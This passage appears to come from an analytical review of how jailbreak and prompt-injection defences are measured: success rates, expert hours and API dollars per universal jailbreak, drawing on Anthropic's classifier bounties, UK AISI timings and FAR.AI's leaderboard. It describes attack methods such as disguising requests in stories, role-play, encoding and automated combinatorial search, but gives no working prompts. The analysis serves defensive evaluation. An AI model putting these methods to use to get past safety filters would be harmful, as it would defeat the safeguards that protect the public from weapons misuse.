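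Later work also suggests that defences outside the model can hold. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) ran an adaptive AI attacker for hundreds of rounds against nine set-ups meant to protect secrets. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. When ordinary program code checked each reply before the user saw it, no secrets got through in 15,000 attacks, though a known secret is one of the easier things for code to look for.

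### People and the search program on the same 29 scenarios

Earlier comparisons of people and programs had given the two sides different tasks or different rules. Nasr and colleagues found 29 scenarios that both the contestants and the search program had attacked. Each scenario consisted of one defence on one model, with a particular user task and attacker's goal. The researchers counted a scenario as a human success if any contestant broke it.

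| Attacker | Share of the 29 scenarios broken |
|---|---|
| All contestants together | 100% |
| Best contestant who tried all 29 | 75% |
| Search program, up to 800 attempts per scenario | 69% |

The program succeeded in 20 of the 29 scenarios (69%), and the best contestant must have succeeded in about 22 (75%). A difference of two scenarios is too small to show which was the better attacker. The best contestant was one of only three people who tried all 29, and the program beat the other two.

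The human attackers' 100% success rate is due in large part to how many of them there were. Up to about 500 people worked on each scenario, while the program had one run. By the formula for repeated attempts, if 300 people each had an independent 1% chance of breaking a scenario, at least one would succeed 95% of the time. The researchers say that people were also more efficient, with the best contestant needing as few as 50 attempts. But that figure counts only the quickest of several hundred people and leaves out everyone else's attempts.

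More runs might have closed the gap. If every run had a 69% chance on every scenario, two runs would break about 90% of them and four would break about 99%. If the program could not break the other nine scenarios, it would stay at 69% however many times it ran. Nasr and colleagues report that results varied a lot between runs, so the first case is probably closer to the truth, but they didn't repeat the runs on these scenarios.

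The two sides also had different information. Contestants saw false names for the models and didn't know whether a defence was in place. When the search program attacked a filter, it received the filter's confidence score after each attempt. Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the adaptive prompt injection challenge LLMail Inject* (2025) describes an earlier contest in which the organisers told entrants about all the defences. Nasr and colleagues recommend that companies do the same for their own red-teamers. With more information, the 500 contestants might have needed fewer attempts.

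People also spent more time on some scenarios than on others, and the comparison counts attempts rather than hours. The researchers say they would trust the result more if everyone had made the same number of attempts on each scenario.

The 29 scenarios differ mostly in the model used, because the organisers chose one user task and one attacker's goal for each defence and used them with several models. A defence that happened to get an easy goal would look weak on all of those models.

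### Why most attempts failed although every scenario broke

The contest's own tables give a very different impression, because 23 of the 30 attempt-level rates they report are below 10%. These rates cover five defences, each on six versions of various models.

| Defence | Attempt-level rates without it | Attempt-level rates with it |
|---|---|---|
| MELON | 1.9% to 11.1% | 0.0% to 2.4% |
| PromptGuard | 0.6% to 9.3% | 1.0% to 23.8% |
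| Prompt Sandwiching | 0.2% to 14.3% | 0.2% to 12.0% |
| Spotlighting | 0.2% to 28.8% | 0.4% to 43.7% |
| Protect AI | 0.0% to 12.8% | 0.0% to 32.5% |

These rates don't contradict the collective 100%, which requires only one successful attempt on each scenario. They also reflect the contestants as much as the defences. In 17 of the 30 cases, the rate was higher with the defence than without it. Repeating the user's request or adding a filter is unlikely to have helped the attackers. More likely, different people made the attempts, or the contestants had practised on the undefended version first. MELON stands out because the rate fell on five of its six models, from 11.1% to 0.4% in one case. It may have made attacks considerably harder for ordinary contestants, an effect the collective figure can't measure.

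The prizes distorted the rates further. A successful attack earned 5,000 points minus the number of tokens in it, and the shortest successful attack on each challenge won $200. Many attempts therefore came from people who had already broken a challenge and were looking for a shorter attack, whereas a criminal would probably have stopped at the first one that worked. Some of the shorter versions would have worked because they were close to a known success, and others would have failed because the contestant had cut too much, so it's hard to tell whether the prizes raised or lowered the rates overall.

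Three of the rates with a defence in place are 0.0% (MELON on Gemini 2.5 Pro and Protect AI on two settings of GPT-5), which seems to conflict with the claim that contestants beat every challenge. Both models are on the study's list for the 29 scenarios, so the zeros may come from those scenarios, but the researchers never list the scenarios individually. If each scenario pairs a model with a defence, at least five are missing from the tables, because only 24 of the 30 rates are for models on that list.

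If the zeros do belong to the 29, the scoring rules could explain them. In the contest, an attack had to achieve the attacker's goal and let the agent finish the user's task. In the study's main results, as in the automated tests, an attack only had to achieve the attacker's goal. An attack that hijacked the agent but spoiled the user's task would therefore count as a success in the comparison despite failing in the contest. Rounding could also explain the zeros, since one success in 3,000 attempts appears as 0.0%. Even if all three were real failures, people would still have broken 26 of the 29 scenarios, or 90%.

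### Should testers assume an attacker with ample computing?

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence works, not how much effort it takes to break. They follow a tradition in cryptography, going back to Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883, of assuming that the enemy knows how the system works and has considerable resources. The result then reflects the strength of the defence rather than a guess about who will attack it.

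Cryptographers rely on attackers having finite computers, but breaking a good cipher would take more computation than any existing technology could supply. Nasr and colleagues refuse to class such ciphers with a defence that a cluster of GPUs can break in 24 hours. They also point out that no experiment can prove a defence robust. A tester can only try very hard to break it and fail, and failing after little effort is weak evidence of robustness.

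The objection is that real attackers have limits, and defenders can tighten them. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) argues this for a related problem, stopping outsiders from copying a model by training on its answers, where money, usage quotas, rate limits and monitoring all restrict how many queries an attacker can make. A defence that multiplies the necessary attempts by ten could be very useful to a company that closes suspicious accounts, even though it would count as broken in a test with an unrestricted attacker. Attackers can get around some of these limits, for instance by spreading queries across intermediaries, but this also costs money.

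The argument about computing matters less than it seems to for most of the twelve defences, because the successful searches had medians between 13 and 110 attempts, which somebody with a modest budget could afford. A limit of 100 attempts would have stopped few of the attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The objection is stronger when applied to the attackers' access. Several of the reinforcement-learning attacks used the probabilities that the target model assigned to particular words, and the search program received the filters' confidence scores. A stranger who plants text on a web page usually sees neither, and may never learn what the victim's agent did. They could practise on their own copy of the product, but wouldn't know the victim's exact settings. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tests both attackers who never query the target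 and attackers who adapt, and assumes that both know everything about the defence except secret credentials.

Testing with an unrestricted attacker is therefore the right way to check a claim that a defence is robust, but it is little help in deciding which of two imperfect defences to buy. Nasr and colleagues say that filters are worth having against unsophisticated attackers. To compare filters for that purpose, a tester would need to measure how much extra effort each one requires from an attacker.

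Testing practice has only partly changed since the study appeared. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that browse the web, includes an adaptive attacker that revises each injection until it works or the attacker reaches a set limit on attempts. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for injection filters, still uses a fixed set of attacks and leaves adaptive attackers for later work.

Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that attacks taken from a large public contest now succeed less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. They consider human red-teaming close to its limit on such models, and they include the 2025 study's search program among the methods that are no longer very effective. But the contest attacks, however inventive, were a fixed set carried over from an earlier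 contest. When Kurakin and colleagues used teams of AI agents that shared notes and revised their attacks together, the agents still hijacked even the most robust models they tested, and more capable attackers succeeded more often.

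## Measuring a defence in hours of expert work

When capable attackers eventually get past nearly every defence, how long they take can be more informative than whether they succeed. Anthropic, which makes Claude, measured how long attackers needed to get past a set of filters called Constitutional Classifiers. It also tested the filters with thousands of machine-written prompts.

The filters are language models trained to recognise dangerous content. As Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) explain in *Constitutional Classifiers*, the developers first write a "constitution", a plain-language list of what is allowed (explaining school chemistry) and what isn't (purifying restricted chemicals). A language model without safety training then writes example requests and answers of both kinds. The developers translate and reword these examples or put them in the form of known jailbreaks, then train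 two classifiers on the results. One checks what the user sends, and the other checks Claude's answer as it appears and cuts it off if it starts to look harmful.

### A low success rate on 10,000 prompts

For the automated test, Anthropic generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts and sent them to Claude 3.5 Sonnet with and without the filters. The prompts targeted ten questions about chemical weapons, and some used techniques that weren't in the filters' training data. According to Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 86% of the prompts succeeded without the filters and 4.4% with them. The filters raised Claude's refusal rate on ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000, and increased computing costs by 23.7%.

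The 4.4% is the share of attempts that succeeded, about 440 successes on only ten base prompts. It doesn't show how many disguises were universal jailbreaks, meaning that they worked on every question. Suppose the test consisted of 1,000 disguises, each applied to all ten questions. The 440 successes could come from 44 universal jailbreaks, or from 440 disguises that each worked on a single question.

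Sharma and colleagues checked whether any single disguise got answers to all ten questions, and none did. But the prompts were a static attack set, so nobody took a disguise that worked on seven questions and spent an afternoon adapting it to the other three.

### Why count universal jailbreaks

Anthropic is mainly worried about somebody without scientific training who wants to make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Such a person would need help with many steps and couldn't tell a correct answer from a wrong one. Sharma and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a simple model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting ten detailed answers is

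0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.6%

A universal jailbreak removes this protection because the steps are no longer independent. The same jailbreak works on nearly all of them, so the attacker effectively has a model without safeguards. The universal jailbreak is therefore a natural unit for measuring defences against this kind of misuse, though estimating risk from it requires further assumptions about who the attackers are. It is a poor unit for misuse that needs only one answer, such as a convincing scam email, where per-prompt success matters more.

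### The invited bounty

In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders for the flaws they find. Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants to attack a prototype of the filters, and about 183 were active over two months. Each could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got Claude to answer ten forbidden questions. An answer counted if its score for detail was at least half that of an answer from a model without safeguards. The participants knew how the system was designed, and for most of the programme they could see which of their answers had passed and then submit once more.

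None of the 113 reports that participants submitted answered all ten questions. Nine answered more than six, so the claim that nobody found a universal jailbreak depends partly on requiring all ten rather than most. Sharma and colleagues defend the strict rule because they think many of the high scores came from exploiting the grading. Some participants reworded a question until it looked almost harmless, and others drew out very long answers that happened to contain some of the right details. When an answer had to match the unguarded model's level of detail, no report answered more than five questions.

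The researchers also reran a tenth of the participants' prompts as an automated test. With both filters on, 0.5% succeeded, compared with 14% on Claude with only its ordinary safety training. Despite this low rate, some reports answered seven or more of the ten questions under the same half-detail standard.

Anthropic describes the effort as more than 3,000 hours, a cautious figure from the low end of its estimate. The mean estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The researchers counted the blocks of time in which each participant used the system, then calibrated the total against participants' own reports of their hours. They acknowledge that this calibration may have made the total too high.

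One report appeared to contain a universal jailbreak, but an error in the set-up had let through up to 128 tokens after the filter flagged an answer. The researchers excluded the report because the classifiers hadn't failed. That is fair if the aim is to judge the classifiers, but a real attacker could exploit a fault in any part of the system.

The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unsellable as a product. A filter that refused everything would withstand any number of hours of attack, so a figure in hours needs to be reported with a refusal rate. The 0.38-point increase in refusals was measured on a later version with smaller classifiers and many more examples of harmless content. The bounty participants never attacked that version, so its low refusal rate and the prototype's thousands of hours don't describe the same system.

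### The public demonstration

In February 2025, Anthropic put a version of the filters online for a week and invited anyone to attack it. The challenge had eight levels, each a question about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 exchanges and about 3,700 hours of work.

Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did so in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of the four had a universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that passes every level. A second had a borderline case, because the participant had to change the jailbreak for some questions and supply parts of the answer for the last one. The other two used jailbreaks that didn't count as universal.

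On 9 February, Jan Leike of Anthropic announced that someone had passed all eight levels after about 3,700 hours but that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak, The Decoder reported. Four days later, Anthropic confirmed one universal jailbreak and gave the same estimate of the hours, so a single event had changed the result from none in 3,700 hours to one.

Chance can strongly affect counts this small. If attackers found universal jailbreaks at an average rate of one per 1,600 hours, they would still have about a 5% chance of finding none in the bounty's 4,720 hours. One discovery in 3,700 hours gives a 95% confidence interval for the true rate of one per 146,000 hours to one per 660 hours. These calculations assume that every hour is equally likely to produce a discovery, which is doubtful because all four successes came at the end of the week, after people had had time to learn.

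The demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions out. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, but on a live service it could investigate accounts that keep triggering them and repair any weakness it found.

### The successor system

Later red-teaming exposed two weaknesses in the filters. Attackers could scatter a request through harmless-looking text for Claude to reassemble, or have Claude answer in a code that only someone who had seen the question could understand. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore replaced the two separate filters with one that reads the answer together with the question. To save money, the final version first screens every conversation with a probe, a classifier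 that reads Claude's internal activity, and sends only about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier.

The researchers tested four versions in bounties with eight target questions. They called an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of the eight with half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Version | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attacks that answered all eight | Time to find | Ordinary traffic refused |
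|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 27 hours on average (the four that answered all eight) | 0.073% |
| Question and answer read together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 100 hours (the one that answered all eight) | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 33 hours on average (high-risk) | 0.036% |
| Final version, with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 30 hours (high-risk) | 0.050% |

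Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that it is the most robust of the four, and it does have the lowest rate of high-risk vulnerabilities per attempt. But it also received the fewest attempts, 198,000. At the first version's rate, that many attempts would produce about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. For universal jailbreaks, which answer all eight questions, the expected number is 1.1, with about a 32% chance of finding none. Finding no universal jailbreak would therefore be unsurprising even if the final version were no better than the first.

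The comparison of discovery times is even weaker. The researchers point out that the quickest high-risk discovery took longer on the final version than on any other. But that version had only one high-risk discovery, and the fastest of 13 discoveries will usually be faster than a single discovery from the same distribution. The versions also guarded different Claude models, and the organisers changed the questions and payments partway through the series.

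Results for the two-stage version depended on who tested it. Nobody in the bounty found an attack that got answers to all eight questions, but Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that experts outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools.

The successor has clearly improved in how much computation it needs and how often it refuses ordinary traffic. The final version needs about a fortieth of the extra computation used by the earliest version to read questions and answers together. It refuses 0.05% of ordinary traffic, which the researchers compare with the 0.38% reported in 2025. But the first version in the table had already cut refusals to 0.073%, so most of that improvement came before the new design.

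### The UK institute's stopwatch

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models in cooperation with their developers, measures how long its own experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), which covers models released up to October 2025, states that the institute has found one for every system it has tested. In the report's best-known comparison, between two systems released six months apart, the first took 10 minutes and the second more than seven hours, about 40 times as long.

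| System | Type of misuse | Time to a universal jailbreak | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier unnamed system | Biological | 10 minutes | A publicly known vulnerability worked |
| Unnamed system released six months later | Biological | Over 7 hours | The expert had to develop a new jailbreak |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | Cyber | 6 hours | Worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had flagged |
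| GPT-5.6 (July 2026) | Cyber | Often within hours | Several rounds, with inside information about the safeguards |

The GPT-5.5 figure comes from The Decoder and the GPT-5.6 result from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

For the 40-fold comparison, the institute tested the same type of misuse on both systems, used expert attackers both times and required a high rate of compliance with harmful requests. The two finished jailbreaks also performed similarly. However, the institute didn't name the systems, so readers can't tell whether the second was the same company's next model or a better-defended model from another company. That matters because the institute found large differences between companies even among recent releases, which it attributes mostly to how much effort each company puts into its defences.

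The 10-minute baseline also covers only the time spent finding and applying a vulnerability that was already public, not the time somebody else spent discovering it, whereas the seven hours include developing a new attack. Part of the 40-fold increase therefore reflects the difference between looking up an attack and inventing one. This is still a real improvement, since the second system had closed off the easier route, but it doesn't mean that inventing an attack became 40 times harder.

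The type of misuse has an equally large effect. Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, reported in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) that attacks took five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Companies have concentrated their strongest filters on biology, where fewer legitimate users need the blocked answers.

This makes it hard to read the 2026 results as a trend. The six hours for GPT-5.5 are hard to compare with the earlier seven because they concern cyberattacks, where a developer has to allow a lot of legitimate security work. For GPT-5.6, the institute also knew the exact wording of the safety policy, could read the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, and could see in real time how the classifiers labelled its messages. OpenAI points out that real attackers have none of this. The institute still found universal cyber jailbreaks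 in every round, even after OpenAI had responded to the previous ones, and some of them worked for long tasks such as developing exploits.

OpenAI had also used more than 700,000 A100 GPU-hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks. With the best one, the model solved 10% of the tasks in CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, while the safeguards were on, and none after OpenAI's fixes. The institute's experts, who had inside information, then found others within hours, so machine hours cannot be converted into expert hours at a fixed rate.

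A refusal rate doesn't convert into hours either. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the previous family. That is a big improvement on those tests, but how much longer the new model would delay an expert depends on whether the 8.5% of requests it didn't refuse include something the expert can build on.

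### Whose hours, and which ones

The figures above count hours in two ways. The 3,700 hours for the public demonstration include the time of everyone who failed, while the institute's seven hours cover one successful attack. Both kinds of figure exist for Anthropic's final filters, with 1,736 hours for all participants and 30 for the person who found the high-risk vulnerability. Someone hiring attackers would pay for only 30 hours if they could pick out the successful one beforehand, but for all 1,736 if they had to hire everyone.

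The total hours also don't show how briefly each person worked. The bounty's 4,720 hours average about 26 per active participant, and the demonstration's 3,700 hours average about 11. On a later version of the filters, the four attacks that got answers to all eight questions took an average of 27 hours. If a universal jailbreak takes one person a week of continuous work, 339 people working 11 hours each may not find one, even though their combined hours are many times greater.

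Attackers also differ in skill. According to Sharma and colleagues, the bounty's participants ranged from newcomers to experienced red-teamers, but the total counts all their hours equally. The UK institute expects that a novice would need far longer than its own staff to develop an attack like the seven-hour one. The institute's times are therefore closer to a minimum for most attackers than to an average.

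Testers also carry knowledge from one model to the next. OpenAI values outside testers who return for each launch because they already understand its safeguards. This helps them find flaws, but it makes times from successive models hard to compare. Some of the work behind a six-hour jailbreak may have been done a year earlier on an older model, so the times could fall even if the defences stayed equally strong. Asking the same experts to attack the old and new systems in random order would reduce the problem, if the companies kept the old systems running.

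An hour of expert work now also includes a good deal of automated work. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The New York Times, 2026) describes Davies's team responding to a refusal by using a custom algorithm to send thousands of automated prompts until the model complies. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. As these tools improve, the human time per jailbreak could drop sharply even if the defence stays the same. One response is to automate the whole attack and measure its cost in dollars. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) does this and reports breaking two leading models for under $300 each.

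Two jailbreaks that took equally long to find may not be equally useful. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions under two attacks that disguise both the request and the answer. The model's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under the other. An attacker who relied on either would get many more wrong answers and might not notice.

The hours also apply only to the first person to find a universal jailbreak. In the formula C(n) = F + cn, F is the fixed effort of finding it, and c, the effort of using it on each further question, is close to zero. Once somebody publishes the jailbreak, other people can use it without spending F. The UK institute's 10-minute result is an example of this.

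How long a published jailbreak keeps working therefore matters about as much as how long it took to find. Developers of hosted models can block a jailbreak once they know about it, and OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each one the institute reported. Such repairs are hard to check. The institute couldn't verify OpenAI's final fix for the GPT-5.5 jailbreak, and it expected more testing of GPT-5.6 to turn up attacks similar to those OpenAI had just dealt with. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, can't repair the copies people already have, and users can switch off any separate filters.

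## Measuring a defence in dollars per reusable jailbreak

If a program does all the searching, testers can measure the cost of an attack in dollars instead of an expert's hours. In July 2026, FAR.AI, a research nonprofit that also tests models for their developers before release, published its *AI Security Leaderboard*. It estimates how much an attacker would pay in API fees, the charges for sending requests to a model by program, to find one universal jailbreak. The estimates range from $58 for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 to more than $14,000 for the best-defended models.

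### 67 building blocks and 1,500 combinations

FAR.AI assembled its attacks from 67 building blocks, most of them adapted from research papers, code repositories and online forums. Twenty-three are core strategies, which hide the harmful request inside something else, such as a story or an unfinished document. Another 21 add context to the request, such as a character for the model to play or a false claim of authority. Seventeen change the form of the text, for example by encoding it, and six are follow-up messages with fixed wording.

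Each attack has one core strategy, any number of the 21 additions, at most one change of form and an optional follow-up. The additions alone can be combined in 2²¹ (about two million) ways, so the 67 blocks produce more than 10⁸ valid combinations. FAR.AI ran 1,500 of them. A program drew 1,000 at random, and one experienced red-teamer specified the other 500. Both sets covered the 23 core strategies about equally, so the red-teamer used judgement in choosing what to add to each strategy.

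None of the 1,500 combinations changed in response to a model's replies, so they are a static attack set, though a far larger and more varied one than most.

### From eight prompts to 72

The 360 base prompts cover five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half state a harmful aim openly, and the other half, which outside experts reviewed, ask for technical information with little legitimate use. Running every combination on every prompt for four models would have taken 2.16 million attempts, so FAR.AI worked in three stages, separately for each domain.

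| Stage | Prompts per domain | Needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 50% |
| 2 | 24 new ones | 50% |
| 3 | All 72 | 75% (54 prompts) |

The first stage took 240,000 attempts and probably missed very little. A combination that works on 75% of a domain's prompts has about a 97% chance of passing, while one that works on 10% has about a 0.5% chance.

A combination that passed the third stage in at least one domain counted as a universal jailbreak. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI's launch statement, misleadingly describes $58 as enough for an attack that drew harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every domain. Grok 4.5 had no universal jailbreak in biology, and the universal jailbreaks that random search found tended to work in a single domain.

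The judge was stricter than the 75% threshold suggests. It combined three automatic scores, for whether the response complied, stayed on the attacker's topic and contained at least half of the harmful details on a checklist. Against human labels on 600 responses, it raised false alarms on 2.3% of failures and missed 23.6% of real successes. If those rates applied to every combination, the formula for measured success rates would give

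0.75 = 0.764α + 0.023(1 − α)

and α, the true success rate, would have to be about 98% for a combination to score 75%. In biology the judge missed a third of the real successes, so a jailbreak that worked every time would score about 67% on average and fail.

Ten combinations did pass the biology test on an older model, Grok 4.3, so the strongest jailbreaks probably produce fuller answers that are easier to recognise. Still, the leaderboard's counts are likely too low. Missed successes are a less plausible explanation for the zeros on Claude and GPT models, because FAR.AI's staff found no real jailbreaks when they read 200 randomly chosen responses from two earlier models in those families.

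### Hundreds of jailbreaks or none

| Model | Random search (1,000 combinations) | Expert-guided (500 combinations) | Average API cost per jailbreak, random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77.0%) | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46.2%) | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 (estimated bound) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 (estimated bound) |

The raw counts understate how much the expert helped, because the expert's set was half the size of the random one. The expert's combinations succeeded at 12 times the rate of the random ones on Grok and 26 times the rate on Gemini.

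Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the previous models from Anthropic and OpenAI, also had no universal jailbreaks. SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 had none of the ten biology jailbreaks that worked on Grok 4.3, but it had about as many jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more, in each of the other four domains.

Gemini had no universal biology jailbreaks either, which suggests that both companies can build stronger defences than they use elsewhere. When FAR.AI sent its prompts to Gemini without any jailbreak, Google's system blocked almost all the biology requests before the model wrote anything, but none of the cyber ones. Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, offered two explanations in Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*: developers started with biology and have had longer to improve those defences, and dangerous requests are easier to separate from legitimate ones in biology.

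### What the expert added

FAR.AI calculated the average success rates of the expert's search and random search for ten pairs of model and domain, five for Grok and five for Gemini. The rank correlation between the two sets of averages was 0.93, where 1 means identical order, so a typical pair's rank differed by about one place between the searches. The expert did best where random search had also done best, so FAR.AI concludes that expertise made attacks on the same weak points more effective and did not uncover different ones.

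The design of the test made this result likely. The expert had to use the same 67 blocks, spread over the same 23 core strategies, and couldn't invent a new strategy or revise an attack after reading a reply. The correlation shows that a random sample predicts well where an expert will succeed with a given pool of techniques. An expert who could use techniques outside that pool might find other weaknesses.

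Most of the expert's advantage seems to have come from choosing better blocks. Because the program had included each block at random, FAR.AI could estimate a block's effect by comparing the success rates of combinations with and without it. The five blocks the expert favoured most, relative to random search, all raised the success rate, while five that the expert left out made almost no difference or lowered it.

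Gleave told Cognitive Revolution that experts also avoid combining two versions of the same trick and have a sense of which techniques will work widely. The expert's jailbreaks worked across three or more domains much more often than the random ones.

A program could learn some of this. It could drop the blocks that didn't help in the first thousand combinations and draw a second thousand from the rest. FAR.AI didn't try this, so we don't know how much of the 12-fold or 26-fold advantage depends on a person.

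The 385 successes on Grok reflect fewer than 385 separate weaknesses. One person chose them all and kept reusing favourite blocks, so a single repair might stop many of them.

### Pricing a search

The headline prices are the total API bill divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. For Grok, 63 jailbreaks at $58 each imply a bill of about $3,700, and for Gemini, 18 at $278 each imply about $5,000. Gemini's price per jailbreak is 4.8 times Grok's. A factor of 3.5 comes from finding fewer jailbreaks, and a factor of about 1.4 comes from the larger bill. A developer could therefore raise its model's price on the leaderboard by charging more per request, without improving the safeguards.

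Most attackers need only one jailbreak and would stop when they found it. For them, FAR.AI uses a second estimate:

cost ≈ price per attempt × combinations tried × attempts per combination

Unlike the cost-aware scores for single prompts, this includes the cost of checking that a jailbreak is reusable. FAR.AI assumes the attacker wants a test with at most a 5% chance of accepting a combination that works on only 75% of requests, and an 80% chance of accepting one that works on 85%. The standard formula for the number of attempts gives

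[(1.645√(0.75 × 0.25) + 0.842√(0.85 × 0.15)) / 0.10]² ≈ 102.6

which rounds up to 103. The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%.

A "blind" attacker makes all 103 attempts with every combination. A sequential attacker makes eight attempts first and continues to 103 only if at least four succeed. If a share s of combinations passes this screen, the sequential attacker makes an average of 8 + 95s attempts per combination. When one in ten passes, the average is 17.5 attempts, about a sixth of the blind attacker's 103.

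| Domain | Grok 4.5, sequential | Grok 4.5, blind | Gemini 3.1 Pro, sequential | Gemini 3.1 Pro, blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $719 | $307 | $3,300 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $838 | $393 | $2,800 |
| Explosives | $164 | $925 | $316 | $1,900 |
| Cyber | $206 | $954 | $581 | $6,200 |
| Biological | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |

Grok is cheaper to break than Gemini by all of these measures, but the ranking of domains by cost depends on the measure. Cyber is Grok's cheapest domain in the headline figures, at $24 per jailbreak, but in the sequential estimate it is the most expensive of the four domains where FAR.AI found any jailbreaks.

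Part of the difference may come from an adjustment for similarity, which the headline figures don't have. FAR.AI measures the overlap between two combinations as the number of blocks they share divided by the number of different blocks in the two together, after leaving out any block common to every combination. Suppose ten equally good jailbreaks overlap with one another by half. The adjustment treats them as

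10² / (10 + 90 × 0.5) ≈ 1.8

independent jailbreaks, and multiplies the cost by 10/1.8, or 5.5.

This is a sensible way to estimate how many separate weaknesses a model has, but it overstates what the attacker FAR.AI describes would pay, because that attacker tries combinations in random order. If ten combinations in a thousand work, the attacker will find one just as quickly whether the ten are near-copies or completely different.

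The dollar amounts also depend on how certain the attacker wants to be. When FAR.AI varied the precision of the final test, the number of attempts, originally 103, ranged from 21 to 441, and the cost changed roughly in proportion. The ranking of the models never changed, so it is more reliable than the dollar figures.

### A lower bound from a thousand failures

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so it could not calculate a cost per jailbreak. It used a statistical bound instead. If a share r of random combinations were universal jailbreaks, the chance of finding none in 1,000 would be (1 − r)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when r is about 0.3%. We can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than one random combination in 334 is a universal jailbreak.

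A blind attacker facing those odds would need, on average, at least

334 × 103 ≈ 34,400 attempts

FAR.AI's bound of $14,200 works out to about 41 cents per attempt, with no adjustment for similarity. The price used to calculate the bound isn't published, but the random search on Grok cost at most about 9 cents per attempt.

FAR.AI's bound of $14,200 for the sequential attacker looks too high. On a model where almost every combination fails the screen, this attacker would make eight attempts with each, for an average of about 2,700 attempts, or roughly $1,100 at the same price per attempt. FAR.AI gives the same bound for both kinds of attacker, as if the sequential one also tested nearly every combination in full. With the lower figure, the ranking would stay the same, but the chemical defences of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would cost at least 11 times as much to break as Grok's, rather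 than the factor of at least 139 that FAR.AI's figures imply.

The bound may also be too low, because it leaves out the expert's 500 failures. On Grok and Gemini, the expert's combinations were at least 12 times as likely to work as random ones. If that advantage held on the other two models, the 500 failures would imply that fewer than 0.05% of random combinations work, and the bound would be about six times higher. But Anthropic and OpenAI may have concentrated on blocking the techniques that experts prefer, which would make the advantage smaller there.

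Whichever figure is right, it is a bound on the average cost. If one combination in 334 worked, an attacker would have a 10% chance of finding one within the first 35 tries. The pool has more than 10⁸ combinations, so even if only 0.01% of them worked, there would be over 10,000 universal jailbreaks, and a random search of 1,000 combinations would miss them all about 90% of the time.

### What the price leaves out

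The $58 and $278 cover only API fees. FAR.AI assumes the attacker already has the tools, so these prices exclude the work of collecting and adapting the blocks and writing the software. They also exclude the red-teamer's time, and FAR.AI gives no price for the expert-guided search. At the $100 an hour assumed in the invented example at the start, one hour of the red-teamer's work would cost more than finding a jailbreak for Grok by random search.

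In the formula C(n) = F + cn, where F is the one-time effort, the leaderboard therefore measures only the computing part of F. FAR.AI's launch statement suggests the human part is small, because someone can find the building blocks of some successful jailbreaks on Google in about 15 minutes. But the *AI Security Leaderboard* explains that its team rewrote most of the techniques, since developers tend to block the exact prompts that circulate publicly. Finding an idea online takes much less time than turning it into a template that works with any request.

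The prices also exclude the cost of getting caught. An attacker who sends thousands of requests about weapons may lose their account, though Gleave considers bans a weak defence for now because resellers offer new accounts. He suggests requiring a deposit of perhaps $500 for access to the latest models. Losing it would cost more than the average API bill for a jailbreak on either Grok or Gemini.

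FAR.AI also left out adaptive attacks, which can work where static ones fail but need a new search against each target. Gleave says the strongest approach combines the two, using persuasion to get past most of the safeguards and then an automated search to make the attack reliable. A model's $14,200 bound does not measure the cost of that approach.

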